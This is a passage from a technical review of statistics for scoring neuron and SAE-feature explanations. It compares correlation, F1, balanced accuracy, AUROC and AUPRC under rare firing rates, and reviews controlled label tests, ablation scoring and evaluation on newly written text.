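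Balanced accuracy and AUROC are also undefined in a sample without active items, because recall can't be measured. Chicco and colleagues point out that a mathematical convention can extend the formula for r to such cases, while no value makes sense for balanced accuracy. But a convention isn't much help here, because if a pipeline records 0 whenever nothing fires, even a perfect explanation of this feature averages 0.06.

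One active token in the sample isn't enough to estimate r reliably either. If we score the explanation "stop after don't" on such a sample, half the time it covers the active token and r is 1. Otherwise it covers nothing, so the predictions are constant and r is again undefined. The average is 1 if we drop the undefined cases and 0.5 if we count them as zero, and neither is close to the 0.707 that a large sample would give. Balanced accuracy stays defined, since a constant prediction scores 0.5 as long as the sample has both active and inactive tokens.

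Cunningham and colleagues used top-and-random samples for this reason, though they consider random fragments preferable if the sample is large enough. They chose only random fragments in which the activation varied, so even these were not quite a natural sample. For a rare feature, each such fragment has at least one active token in 64, or about 1.6%.

Cunningham and colleagues also computed scores from the random fragments alone, which were much lower, as Bills and colleagues had found for neurons. Cunningham and colleagues expected small random samples to underestimate the true correlation because they would often miss a feature's few large activations. That may partly explain the lower scores, but if the explanation is too broad, r should fall with the positive share even in an unlimited sample. The lower scores could therefore be underestimates, or they could be fairer estimates for explanations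 whose scores the top fragments had inflated.

### Going back to the natural firing rate

An evaluator who knows how the sample was drawn can correct for the sampling. In a half-active sample for a feature with p = 0.001, each active item gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 and each inactive item a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. Computing r with these weights brings the broad explanation's score from 0.999 back to 0.707. Measuring R and f on the sample and replacing π with p in the formula gives the same result. *Mind your prevalence!* (Guesné, Hanser and colleagues, 2024), a paper on models that predict the activity of chemicals, shows that this correction works for any statistic computed from the counts of right and wrong yes/no predictions. Balanced accuracy, for example, is plain accuracy recalibrated to a sample with 50% positives.

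The correction is right on average, but it can't account for false alarms that don't appear in the sample. With 50 random negatives, the estimate of f for the broad explanation is usually 0, which makes the reweighted correlation 1. If one false alarm appears, the estimate of f is 0.02, twenty times too high, and the correlation drops to 0.22. Neither result is close to the true correlation of 0.707.

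So the sample has to include more of the informative items in the first place. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (the same study as *Beyond Top Activations*), do this with importance sampling. They wanted the correlation between a neuron's activations and human labels over a whole image dataset, and found that a small uniform sample often contains no example of the concept at all. Their method has three steps:

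1. A cheap image-and-text model guesses how likely each image is to contain the concept.
2. The chance of drawing an image is proportional to the size of the product of its standardised activation and its standardised guess, with a small constant added inside so that no image is excluded.
3. Each human label gets a weight equal to the image's chance under uniform sampling divided by its actual chance.

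This needed about 30 times fewer labels than uniform sampling to reach the same error. Sampling on the squared activation alone, with no guess about the concept, also beat uniform sampling, though by less.

They measured this saving on neurons in ResNet-50, an image classifier, and it may not carry over to features as sparse as ours. Applied to "the word stop" with accurate guesses, their rule would use over 99% of its labels on true positives, and 300 labels would include 0.3 false alarms on average. A simpler design for a sparse feature is to draw one sample from the active tokens to measure recall, and another from the tokens that the explanation covers to measure precision. Fifty covered tokens would contain about 25 false alarms, compared with 0.05 in fifty labels under their rule. Recall and precision then give F1, or a good approximation to r. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest a similar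 design that measures recall with human raters and precision on newly generated inputs. The drawback is that finding the covered tokens requires running the predictor, or a fast filter such as a word search, over a lot of text.

### Negatives that resemble the positives

Another remedy is to keep balanced accuracy but use harder negatives, because the score depends heavily on which negatives are chosen, though not on how many. Suppose half of the 50 negatives are uses of "stop" where the feature does not fire. The broad explanation wrongly covers those 25, so f is 0.5 and balanced accuracy falls from 0.9995 to 0.75, level with the narrow explanation. If all 50 are such uses, it falls to 0.5, the same as guessing.

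Chen proves a limit on the balanced accuracy of rules that use only how an item was constructed, and the proof works for any property of the items. A rule that uses only one property can have a balanced accuracy of at most ½(1 + D), where D is the largest difference between the share of positives and the share of negatives in any set of that property's values. If positives and negatives have the same mix of topics, for example, D is 0 and an explanation that names only the topic scores exactly 0.5. The choice of negatives therefore determines which distinctions an explanation gets credit for.

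The drawback is that the score no longer refers to any natural body of text. Two teams that define hard negatives differently will get different balanced accuracies for the same explanation, and nobody can reweight either result unless the team that produced it recorded how common its hard negatives are. Hard negatives work well for choosing between explanations of one unit, because both are tested on the same items, but less well for comparing units.

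### The case for ignoring the firing rate

Independence from the positive share is not a defect in itself, since it gives balanced accuracy and AUROC a fixed chance level. A guess that ignores the text scores 0.5 on average on both, whatever the sample. F1 has no fixed chance level, and an explanation that covers everything gets 0.667 if half the items are active and 0.002 if one in a thousand is. The chance level of AUPRC is the positive share itself. Correlation also has a fixed chance level, because blind guessing gives an r of 0 on average at any positive share.

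Correlation can mislead comparisons between features that fire at different rates. Suppose two explanations both have a recall of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.001, but one feature fires on 1% of tokens and the other on 0.01%. Both explanations have a balanced accuracy of 0.95. The correlation is 0.90 for the common feature and 0.27 for the rare one, because false alarms make up 10% of the tokens that the common feature's explanation marks as active and 92% for the rare feature's. A researcher who compares the features by correlation would conclude that the rare feature has a much worse explanation, even though both explanations separate active from inactive tokens equally well.

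Whether that conclusion is wrong depends on where the false alarms come from. If they come from a scoring model that misreads a fixed fraction of tokens, the false-alarm rate is similar for all features, and the scorer's errors lower r more for rare ones. Human labels have the same problem. The raters in the crowdsourcing study by Oikarinen and colleagues were wrong 13% of the time, even on clear concepts such as "lizard". With that error rate and a concept present in one item in a thousand, a perfect explanation would have an r of 0.07 but a balanced accuracy of 0.87. If the false alarms come from the explanation's wording, however, their number usually scales with how often the feature fires. For example, the explanation "the word stop" covers about twice as many tokens as it should. For errors of this kind, precision is stable, so r and F1 are the statistics that can be compared across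 rare features.

Chicco and colleagues recommend correlation overall, but say that the share of positives in a test set is often arbitrary, and that it may then be best to ignore statistics that depend on that share. The share in a top-and-random sample is arbitrary in this way. Guesné and colleagues construct an example in which a model gets worse at recognising both positives and negatives on a second test set. Balanced accuracy correctly falls, but correlation rises because the share of positives is different.

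McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that AUPRC is not, as a general rule, better than AUROC when one class is rare. They found 424 papers claiming that it is, 167 of them without a citation. Both statistics average the false-alarm rate above each active item's score, but AUPRC first divides each rate by the share of all items above that score. This gives mistakes near the top of the ranking more weight, whether or not active items are rare.

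Suppose six tokens, ranked from highest prediction to lowest, are inactive, active, inactive, inactive, inactive, active. AUROC is 0.375 and AUPRC is 0.417. Swapping the top two tokens or the bottom two corrects one pair and raises AUROC to 0.5 in either case, but AUPRC rises to 0.667 with the top swap and only to 0.45 with the bottom one. McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend AUROC if the use is unknown or misses are especially harmful, and AUPRC if only the top of the ranking matters and false positives are expensive, as in choosing molecules for laboratory trials. They also reject the complaint that AUROC is misleadingly high on rare classes, because comparing models depends on which one scores higher, not on how high the scores are.

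This argument removes a bad reason for preferring AUPRC, but it doesn't solve AUROC's problem in the "stop" example. There, AUROC ranks "the word stop" above the other explanation because it counts one miss as heavily as 999 false alarms. By McDermott and colleagues' test, the choice of statistic should depend on how much each kind of mistake matters. AUROC's weighting is reasonable for someone who must not overlook any text that activates the feature. It is poorly suited to someone who wants to know what the feature responds to, because "the word stop" omits the condition that distinguishes the feature from the word.

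### What counts as active

Zero is the obvious threshold for counting a token as active for an SAE feature, but there is no obvious threshold for a neuron whose activation is rarely exactly zero. The choice of threshold affects the statistics differently. In the earlier eight-token example, the true activations were (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6) and the predictions were (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 4, 4, 8). If only the 6 counts as active, AUROC rises from 0.958 to 1, while balanced accuracy falls from 0.917 to 0.857 and F1 falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Correlation needs no threshold, so it stays at 0.884.

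Oikarinen and colleagues count a fixed share α of each unit's highest activations as active, and tune α for each statistic on a small set of held-out units. This gives every unit the same share of positives, which makes scores easier to compare, but it can misrepresent a unit whose real firing rate is different. For example, our feature fires on one token in a thousand. If an explanation predicts those firings perfectly but α is 0.0001, only the strongest tenth of them count as active. The explanation's precision drops to 0.1 and its F1 to 0.18, but its balanced accuracy is still above 0.999. If α is 0.05, most of the tokens counted as active have zero activation. The same explanation then has a recall of 0.02 and a balanced accuracy of 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

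## Controlled tests with altered labels and known neurons

Oikarinen and colleagues ran two kinds of controlled test on 18 statistics. They represented each description as a list of labels showing whether a concept is present in each input. In one test, they corrupted the labels of a unit's correct description and checked whether its score fell. In the other, they scored correct and incorrect descriptions together and checked whether the correct ones scored highest. Most of the labels come from annotated datasets, so a weak simulator can't distort the result.

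### Deleting and adding labels

Suppose a unit responds to lizards, and every lizard in a set of images has a correct label. The missing-labels test deletes each of these labels with probability one half, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds false "lizard" labels to random other images until the number of labels roughly doubles, which imitates an explanation that is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues put each statistic on a scale from 0 to 1 and measure the share of units whose score falls by more than 0.001. A statistic passes if this share is above 90% in both tests, for real units and for simulated ones.

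The real units come from eight settings. Four use the output layer or a late hidden layer of an image classifier trained on objects (ImageNet) or scenes (Places365). Two use units trained to detect attributes of birds, such as wing colour. The other two use the output layers of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL, where each unit gives the probability of one of the 500 most common tokens coming next. In the table below, the first two columns are averages over all eight settings, and the last two are averages over the GPT-2 settings alone.

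| Statistic | Missing labels: all | Extra labels: all | Missing labels: GPT-2 | Extra labels: GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 98.1% | 100% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 98.6% | 100% |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | 92.4% | 99.1% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | 98.8% | 9.6% |
| AUROC | 95.0% | 59.2% | 94.9% | 46.4% |
| Plain accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 1.7% | 16.7% |
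| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | 98.8% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 48.3% | 100% |
| Pearson, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | 72.0% | 49.4% |
| Spearman correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | 38.6% | 28.4% |
| Spearman, top-and-random | 80.0% | 59.8% | 65.1% | 51.1% |

The five statistics that pass are Pearson correlation, F1, IoU, AUPRC and cosine similarity, which is Pearson correlation without subtracting the means. Only Pearson correlation and cosine similarity stay above 90% in every setting. On the output units of the Places365 classifier, deleting half the labels lowered AUPRC for 84% of units and F1 for only 57%.

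A very strict cut-off for counting an image as active would explain the low figure for F1. If only four images count as active, and all four are among the 100 with the right label, F1 is 8/104, or 0.077. If the deletion then leaves 50 labels, three of them on active images, F1 rises to 6/54, or 0.111. Recall results from one ImageNet classifier are indirect evidence that some of the tuned cut-offs were this strict. Recall fell for 99.6%, 95.9% and 75.3% of units when the test kept a third, a half and three quarters of the labels. These figures are close to the chances of at least one active image losing its label if exactly five images counted as active, which are 99.6%, 96.9% and 76.3%.

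A statistic that does not respond to the change can have a rate near 0% or near 50%, so the failing percentages need careful interpretation. Adding labels can never lower recall, so its rate is 0%. Deleting labels at random leaves precision unchanged on average, but in any one draw precision rises for some units and falls for others, so its rate is near 50%.

Balanced accuracy's average of 53.7% depends mainly on how common the concepts are in the eight settings. Its rate is about 10% on GPT-2, 24% on the ImageNet output units, 99% on the Places365 output units and 100% on the birds. Doubling a perfect description's coverage lowers balanced accuracy by p/(2(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of inputs containing the concept. This loss exceeds 0.001 only if the concept is present in more than about one input in 500. An ImageNet class makes up one image in 1,000, a Places365 class about one in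 365, and each bird attribute at least one in 20. Few tokens are as common as one in 500. For sparse features, the GPT-2 figure is a better guide than the average.

By the paper's own definitions, AUROC equals balanced accuracy when labels are yes/no, but their results differ even on the hidden units, where both use the same cut-off. On the hidden layer of ResNet-50, adding labels lowers AUROC for 49% of units and balanced accuracy for 21%. The difference must come from how the team computed AUROC, so the balanced accuracy row is probably the better estimate for both.

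### Where each statistic starts to fail

Real units differ in many ways at once, so the paper also simulates ideal units that are active exactly when the concept is present and differ only in firing rate. Each figure below is the share of 1,000 simulated trials, each with 500,000 inputs, in which adding false labels lowered the score by more than 0.001.

| Statistic | p = 0.499 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.0001 |
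|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation, F1, AUPRC | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Balanced accuracy, AUROC | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 48.4% | 0% |
| Pearson, top-and-random | 100% | 92.8% | 22.6% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| Spearman correlation | 100% | 100% | 5.6% | 3.2% | 11.6% |

When labels are missing instead, correlation, F1, AUPRC, balanced accuracy and AUROC all pass at every firing rate. Plain accuracy drops to 0% at a firing rate of 0.001, and Spearman correlation to 22.7%.

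For ideal units, correlation's fall approaches 0.146 under both kinds of damage as firing becomes rarer. This is half of 1 − √½, because correlation's range of −1 to 1 has been rescaled to 0 to 1. When labels are added, the expected fall in plain accuracy equals the firing rate. At a firing rate of 0.001, this fall equals the threshold, so random variation puts about half the trials on each side. When labels are missing, the expected fall is half the firing rate, which is below the threshold, so 0% of trials reach it.

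In top-and-random samples, correlation detects the broad explanation whenever the sample contains a false label. Oikarinen and colleagues draw 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 at random. If each random input has a false label with probability p, the chance that at least one of the 25 does is 1 − (1 − p)²⁵, or 92.8%, 22.2%, 2.5% and 0.2% at the four lower firing rates. These values almost exactly match the simulated detection rates.

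This makes the test harsher than the simulation scoring it is meant to represent. OpenAI's procedure uses whole fragments of text, and the earlier example of ten fragments had 635 inactive tokens. At a firing rate of 0.001, the chance of at least one random false label among those tokens is 47%, compared with 2.5% among 25 inputs. That still means missing the problem about half the time, which is poor, and at a firing rate of 0.0001 the chance of a false label is only 6%. Even so, the figures for top-and-random correlation shouldn't be applied unchanged to scores like those of Bills and colleagues.

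For real units with rare concepts, the extra-labels rate for top-and-random correlation stays between 45% and 51%. We would expect this if the team drew a fresh sample for each score, since the score would then go up or down by chance. Oikarinen and colleagues connect this weakness to Huang and colleagues' finding that some neuron explanations had very high top-and-random correlations but fairly low F1.

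### Does a fall below 0.001 matter?

The threshold of 0.001 decides whether balanced accuracy fails. On the ImageNet output units, the paper repeats the extra-labels test with thresholds ten times smaller and ten times larger:

| Statistic | Fall above 0.0001 | Fall above 0.001 | Fall above 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99.8% | 23.1% | 3.8% |
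| AUROC | 84.8% | 29.3% | 11.6% |
| Spearman correlation | 48.9% | 37.1% | 1.3% |

Balanced accuracy passes both tests in this setting at the smallest threshold, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the choice of threshold mostly doesn't matter. The paper argues that balanced accuracy still fails with a lower threshold, but at lower firing rates. If a statistic must fall by at least some fixed amount at every firing rate, however low, F1 meets the requirement for any amount below one third, but no positive amount is small enough for balanced accuracy to meet it. This argument is fair for SAE features, since some of them fire less than once in 10,000 tokens.

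The reply is about how far the score falls, but someone choosing between two explanations only needs to know whether it falls. If an ideal unit fires once in 1,000 inputs, a sample with 3,000 random inactive inputs has a 95% chance of including at least one that the broad explanation wrongly labels as active. Balanced accuracy and correlation both fall exactly when the sample includes such an input, so with the same data they are equally good at ranking the correct explanation above the broad one.

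Correlation's larger fall matters outside the label tests, which only compare damaged descriptions with the correct one. A researcher usually has several imperfect explanations and no correct one, and balanced accuracy then favours the broad ones, as in the "stop" example. A penalty of 0.0005 is also hard to detect after averaging over units, or when the scoring model makes errors.

Changing how much the labels are altered has a similar effect to changing the threshold. On the ImageNet output units, increasing the number of labels by a third lowers balanced accuracy enough to count for only 9% of units, while tripling it does so for 64%. Correlation drops enough for more than 99% of units throughout.

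Random false labels also differ from the mistakes in real explanations, such as "dog" for a unit that responds to one breed. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore replaced the labels of 1,000 ImageNet classes with those of the smallest broader category in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. Correlation (100% with random labels, 99.6% with WordNet's), F1 and AUPRC barely change, but balanced accuracy rises from 0% to 64.5% and top-and-random correlation from 47.5% to 70.1%, although the paper describes the results as essentially identical to those for random labels.

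The size of the categories probably explains much of this. Random labels always double the coverage, whereas a WordNet category can contain many classes. If it contains four, the description covers four times as many images as it should, and balanced accuracy falls by about 0.0015 instead of 0.0005. So balanced accuracy can detect realistic mistakes if they are large enough, but it passes in only about two thirds of these cases.

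### Matching units to known concepts

The other kind of test checks whether a statistic can pick out correct descriptions among many wrong ones. In an ImageNet classifier, for example, the correct concept for each output unit is the class it was trained to recognise. Oikarinen and colleagues score every unit against every concept, rank all the pairs together by score, and calculate the AUPRC, counting a pair as positive if the concept is the correct one for that unit. The AUPRC is 1 if every correct pair scores above every incorrect pair, and close to 0 if the scores are random, because very few pairs are correct. They tune the cut-offs for activity on 5% of the units and test on the rest.

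The paper gives the number of settings as ten, eight and four in different places. The averages match the ten settings listed in its appendix, eight with images and two with GPT-2. The last column below shows one image setting, an ImageNet classifier to which the team added 400 units for broader categories.

| Statistic | All ten | Eight vision | Two language | ImageNet with broader categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
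| Pearson correlation | 0.877 | 0.847 | 0.995 | 0.940 |
| AUPRC | 0.841 | 0.803 | 0.99 | 0.884 |
| F1 | 0.814 | 0.774 | 0.972 | 0.876 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.798 | 0.750 | 0.991 | 0.746 |
| AUROC | 0.765 | 0.740 | 0.867 | 0.714 |
| Recall | 0.672 | 0.594 | 0.985 | 0.083 |
| Pearson, top-and-random | 0.661 | 0.646 | 0.720 | 0.437 |
| Spearman, top-and-random | 0.342 | 0.401 | 0.104 | 0.178 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.085 | 0.103 | 0.014 | 0.013 |

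Correlation ranks first on average, but the language results don't consistently favor statistics that pass the label tests over those that fail. On GPT-2, balanced accuracy and even recall beat F1. This is probably because the concepts are single tokens, which never overlap. No wrong concept is a broader version of the right one, so ignoring false alarms does little harm.

With only ImageNet's 1,000 original classes, recall, balanced accuracy, F1 and correlation all scored above 0.998. Adding broader categories lowered recall to 0.083, because a category such as "dog" covers every image that activates the unit for one breed and so gets the same recall as the correct description. Balanced accuracy fell to 0.746 and top-and-random correlation to 0.437, while correlation fell only to 0.940. This setting is the most relevant to explanations, which are often too broad.

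Combining balanced accuracy with an inverse version can partly repair it. The inverse version treats the concept as the truth and the unit as the prediction, so it averages precision with the share of inputs outside the concept on which the unit is inactive. The harmonic mean of the two versions passes the simulated label tests at every firing rate and reaches 0.889 on ImageNet with broader categories, slightly ahead of F1. The paper recommends more study before anyone relies on such combinations.

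Correlation has a higher average than AUPRC only because of the two bird settings, where correlation scores 0.888 and 0.468 and AUPRC scores 0.671 and 0.298. In the other eight settings, both average about 0.93. AUPRC scores higher in all three settings that the appendix lists as using labels from SigLIP, a model that estimates how well an image matches a phrase. On ImageNet with broader categories, for instance, AUPRC scores 0.751 with these labels and correlation scores 0.703. These three settings resemble automated scoring of explanations more closely than the settings with true labels do, because automated scoring also depends on a model's imperfect, graded judgements.

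Spearman correlation scores very low because ties in the yes/no labels limit how high it can go. If a label applies to one input in 1,000, even a perfect match with untied activations scores only about 0.055. A label that applies to half the inputs could reach 0.87. A wrong but common concept that is only weakly associated with the activations can therefore outscore a correct but rare one. Spearman does better on the bird attributes, which are all fairly common, scoring 0.42 and 0.22. The Anthropic papers used graded predictions instead of yes/no labels, so 0.085 isn't an estimate of how well their scores work.

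### One list for all units

Putting all the pairs in one list makes the matching test stricter than choosing an explanation for a single unit. Suppose the correct and incorrect concepts score 0.6 and 0.1 for one unit, and 0.95 and 0.7 for another. The correct concept scores higher within each unit, but the combined list has an AUPRC of only 0.833 because the second unit's incorrect concept scores higher than the first unit's correct one.

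A statistic can lose points here because its scores aren't comparable between units, even if it ranks the explanations of each unit perfectly. This penalty is reasonable if the scores will be used to find the best-explained neurons, as OpenAI used them, but it is less relevant to choosing among candidate explanations of one neuron. A test for that purpose would count how often the correct concept ranks first for its own unit, which the paper doesn't report.

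### Units unlike the ones people explain

Neither kind of test includes SAE features or hidden neurons of a language model. The GPT-2 units are outputs for common tokens, and their training gives them a clear meaning. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that such units may differ systematically from hidden ones and caution against relying too strongly on the matching results. They are more confident in the label tests because the simulated units fail the same way, for a mathematical reason that doesn't depend on the type of network.

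The label tests also include hidden units in two image classifiers. Nobody knows the correct concept for these units, so the team used the concept with the highest IoU for each. This favours IoU, and also F1, because the two always rank concepts in the same order. Both statistics pass on at least 99.8% of the hidden units, whereas F1 passes on 57% of the Places365 output units.

A statistic can also pass the tests without being a good one. Cosine similarity passes the label tests and comes second in the matching test, at 0.867. But when the team added 1 to every activation of one set of bird units, cosine similarity's matching score dropped from 0.899 to 0.044, while the scores of all the other statistics stayed the same. Cosine similarity doesn't subtract the mean, so a unit with a high average activation looks similar to any concept that is nearly always present. The authors therefore recommend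 Pearson correlation instead.

Explained variance was not among the 18 statistics. For an ideal, rarely firing unit, the earlier formulas predict that raw explained variance would fall by 0.5 with missing labels and by 1 with extra ones. Because it has no lower bound, it would need a different scale from the one used in these tests.

### When the labels themselves are wrong

The label tests assume that the original labels are complete and correct. Some evaluations break this assumption by design. They use a generative model to create inputs that show a concept, and treat every input in an ordinary dataset as a negative, although some of those inputs contain the concept too. A statistic that is insensitive to missing labels has an advantage in these evaluations. Oikarinen and colleagues accept this reasoning but say that such a statistic should not be used alone.

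False labels cause the opposite problem, because the sensitivity that lets correlation pass the extra-labels test also makes it vulnerable to labelling errors. In their crowdsourcing study, Oikarinen and colleagues chose correlation because it passes the tests, and then had to correct for their raters' 13% error rate. They used Bayes' rule to combine several ratings of an image with an initial estimate of the probability that the concept was present. If that estimate is 1%, one "yes" raises the probability to only 6%, while three "yes" ratings out of three raise it to 75%. Combining ratings this way reduced the number needed for a given accuracy about fivefold. The team checked the method against ImageNet labels, which also contain some errors and ambiguities, according to the supplement to *Beyond Top Activations*. They tried to limit these by choosing clear classes.

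The label tests mostly use whole datasets, so they can't show whether a score would come out the same if someone repeated the evaluation. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) redrew the activating examples for SAE features in two language models and measured the share of the variance in scores that came from stable differences between features. For simulation scored by correlation, the estimates were −0.02 and −0.05, so a feature's score in one draw didn't help predict its score in the next. For detection scored by AUROC, they were 0.18 and 0.07, which is slightly better but still poor. The two procedures differ in task as well as statistic, so correlation may not be the cause of simulation's lower estimates. When the team changed only the wording of the explanations, simulation reached 0.86 and 0.93, about as high as detection's 0.82 and 0.93.

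## Checks against ablation, human judgement and new text

A statistic can pass every label test and still not measure what a researcher cares about, such as the unit's effect on the model's output or whether people can understand the explanation. Bills and colleagues started the practice of checking scores against such criteria when they introduced the simulation procedure. They compared correlation with a measure of how well simulated activations reproduce a neuron's effect on GPT-2's output, and with people's preferences between explanations. Other researchers have since added tests on newly written text and experiments that swap or amplify activations inside the model.

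### Ablation scoring

Ablation scoring tests whether the simulated activations can stand in for the real ones while the model runs. As Atkinson and Feucht describe it, the method runs the model on each text in three ways:

1. with nothing changed;
2. with the simulated value in place of the neuron's real activation on every token;
3. with the neuron's mean activation in place of the real one on every token.

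Each run gives a probability distribution over the next token at every position. Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two such distributions P and Q are, and is 0 if they are identical:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), where M = ½(P + Q)

The score compares the damage from the simulated values with the damage from the mean, averaging over positions and texts:

ablation score = 1 − (average JSD between runs 2 and 1) / (average JSD between runs 3 and 1)

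A score of 1 means the model's output is the same as with the real activations. A score of 0 means the simulation does no better than the mean, and a negative score means it does worse.

This has the same form as raw explained variance, with JSD in place of squared error. For small changes the two are even closer, because JSD then grows with the square of the change. If cᵢ is the sensitivity of the output to the neuron on token i, and changes on different tokens don't interact, then

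ablation score ≈ 1 − Σ cᵢ(aᵢ − sᵢ)² / Σ cᵢ(aᵢ − ā)²

If the sensitivity is the same on every token, this equals raw explained variance, and if the predictions are also calibrated, it equals r². So there is good theoretical reason to expect correlation to track ablation, provided the simulated values are on the right scale before they go into the network.

The approximate ablation score can differ from r² if the output's sensitivity varies across tokens. In the eight-token example, both are 0.781 for the calibrated predictions when sensitivity is equal. Changing the sensitivity leaves the correlation the same, but the ablation score falls to −0.28 if the output is ten times as sensitive on the sixth token, where the simulator gives a false alarm, and rises to 0.92 if it is ten times as sensitive on the last token instead.

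According to Atkinson and Feucht, Bills and colleagues found correlation to be "a reasonable proxy" for ablation scoring, and mostly used correlation because ablation takes a lot of compute. This supports correlation as a measure of fit, but it can't decide between r and calibrated explained variance for a single neuron, because both rank its explanations the same way when r is positive.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) overstates the result when it describes correlation as a proxy for causal importance, because the ablation score divides importance out. If a neuron's effect on the output became much weaker on every token, the numerator and denominator would shrink together and the score would barely change. A neuron that hardly affects the model can therefore score 1. The denominator alone would be a better measure of importance, and it doesn't depend on the explanation.

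### What people prefer and what they can label

GPT-4 was both explainer and simulator, so an explanation could have worked as a private code that GPT-4 understood and people didn't. Atkinson and Feucht report that Bills and colleagues tested for this and found that people preferred the higher-scoring explanations. According to OpenAI's acknowledgements, contractors both wrote and evaluated explanations for these experiments.

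The result eases the worry about codes, but it is weaker evidence of accuracy. A person can prefer an explanation because it is specific and well phrased, without noticing that it omits half of the cases. Oikarinen and Weng also address the worry about codes. They require the explainer and simulator to be different models, so that a high score can't come from one model having the same misunderstanding in both roles. In their experiments, however, both are versions of SigLIP, an image-and-text model, and versions trained in similar ways could still share some misunderstandings.

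*From Input to Output* (2026) compares an automated score with human ratings. Two researchers experienced with SAEs rated how plausible the interpretations of 40 features were, without seeing the scores. They agreed closely with each other (a Spearman correlation of 0.865), and the automated score matched each researcher's pass/fail verdict on more than 92% of the features. The sample deliberately included features with low, middle and high scores, which makes agreement easier than among features with similar scores. The researchers judged plausibility, so a convincing but wrong interpretation could get a high rating from them as well as a high automated score.

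People can provide a stricter check by labelling inputs instead of rating explanations, as they did in the crowdsourcing study. This prevents an explanation's wording from raising its score, but the labels are noisy. *Beyond Top Activations* estimates that using 180 images per neuron and three raters per image, at about $2.20 per explanation, gives an error of about 20–25% in the correlation. An error that large would make small differences between statistics hard to confirm.

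*SAEBench* (2025) cites a finding by Paulo and colleagues that language models' judgements correlate with human ones in detection. This supports using a model to label examples, whichever statistic summarizes the labels.

### High correlation, low F1

In its announcement, OpenAI says that explanations scoring at least 0.8 account for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior" according to GPT-4, but such a score doesn't show that the explanation holds for other text. A drop in scores on new text would matter less if every explanation's score dropped by a similar amount. For one scorer that Chen tested, simulation scores were higher on stored snippets than on natural text, but the results didn't show that the ranking had changed.

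Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the best of OpenAI's explanations on text written for the purpose. They took a random 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with scores of at least 0.8 and treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron activates on all and only the strings it describes. Two sets of sentences tested the two halves of this claim:

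- To find false alarms, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation, and put each into a sentence.
- To find misses, the team searched a large corpus for strings that activate the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each one fit the explanation.

The team checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid, and removed the invalid and ambiguous ones. A neuron counted as active if its activation was above zero. On average, the explanations had a precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0, so the real ones carried information, but they were wrong far more often than readers might expect from their scores above 0.8.

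Both numbers can be right, partly because OpenAI's small random samples rarely include texts where a broad explanation wrongly predicts that the neuron will fire. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a neuron fires only on "2000" but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", there is about a 0.5% chance that OpenAI's sample of five random texts includes one. In Huang and colleagues' test, "2001" would make up half of the strings that fit the explanation, so precision would be 0.5.

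Misses can also have little effect on correlation, even on natural text. Suppose a neuron activates at 10 on the tokens its explanation covers and at 1 on an equal number of tokens the explanation misses. If the neuron rarely fires, a prediction of 1 on the covered tokens and 0 elsewhere has a correlation of about 0.995 with the activations. Its recall is only 0.5 and its F1 is 0.667, because both count weak activations as heavily as strong ones.

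F1 on this kind of test text doesn't estimate F1 on natural text either, because each phrase on GPT-3.5's list counts equally, however rare it is in ordinary writing. If "2000" were nine times as common as "2001", the explanation's precision would be 0.9 on natural text but still 0.5 on the list. The lower figure is useful for checking whether the explanation has the right boundaries, and the higher one for judging how well it predicts activations on ordinary text.

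Using zero as the threshold for activity explains little of the shortfall. Huang and colleagues also fitted a linear probe to each neuron's activation, which for a single neuron means choosing a threshold and a direction. F1 rose only from 0.56 to 0.60, while F1 for random pairings rose from 0 to 0.29, so the margin over chance shrank.

Within the 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with OpenAI's score, but all of these neurons had scores between 0.8 and 1. A relationship that is strong over a wide range can be weak within a narrow one. For example, a correlation of 0.6 across all neurons would shrink to about 0.15 in a group whose scores vary a fifth as much, assuming a linear relationship with even scatter. The result is good evidence against ranking the best neurons by their scores, but it doesn't show whether explanations that score 0.8 are better than those that score 0.3.

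It also doesn't show that F1 is better than correlation, because Huang and colleagues changed the text and the statistic together. On a sample with few false alarms, F1 would also have failed to identify the overly broad explanations, as the "stop" example showed. Calculating correlation on their sentences, or F1 on OpenAI's, would separate the two effects.

### Swapping activations between prompts

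Huang and colleagues' second test was causal. If a neuron represents years, changing its activation should change how the model reasons about years. For example, they would run the model on "The year after 2000 is", record the neuron's activation, and insert that value while the model reads "The year after 2023 is". If the neuron represents the year, the model should continue with 2001 instead of 2024. The score is the share of prompt pairs for which the output changes as expected.

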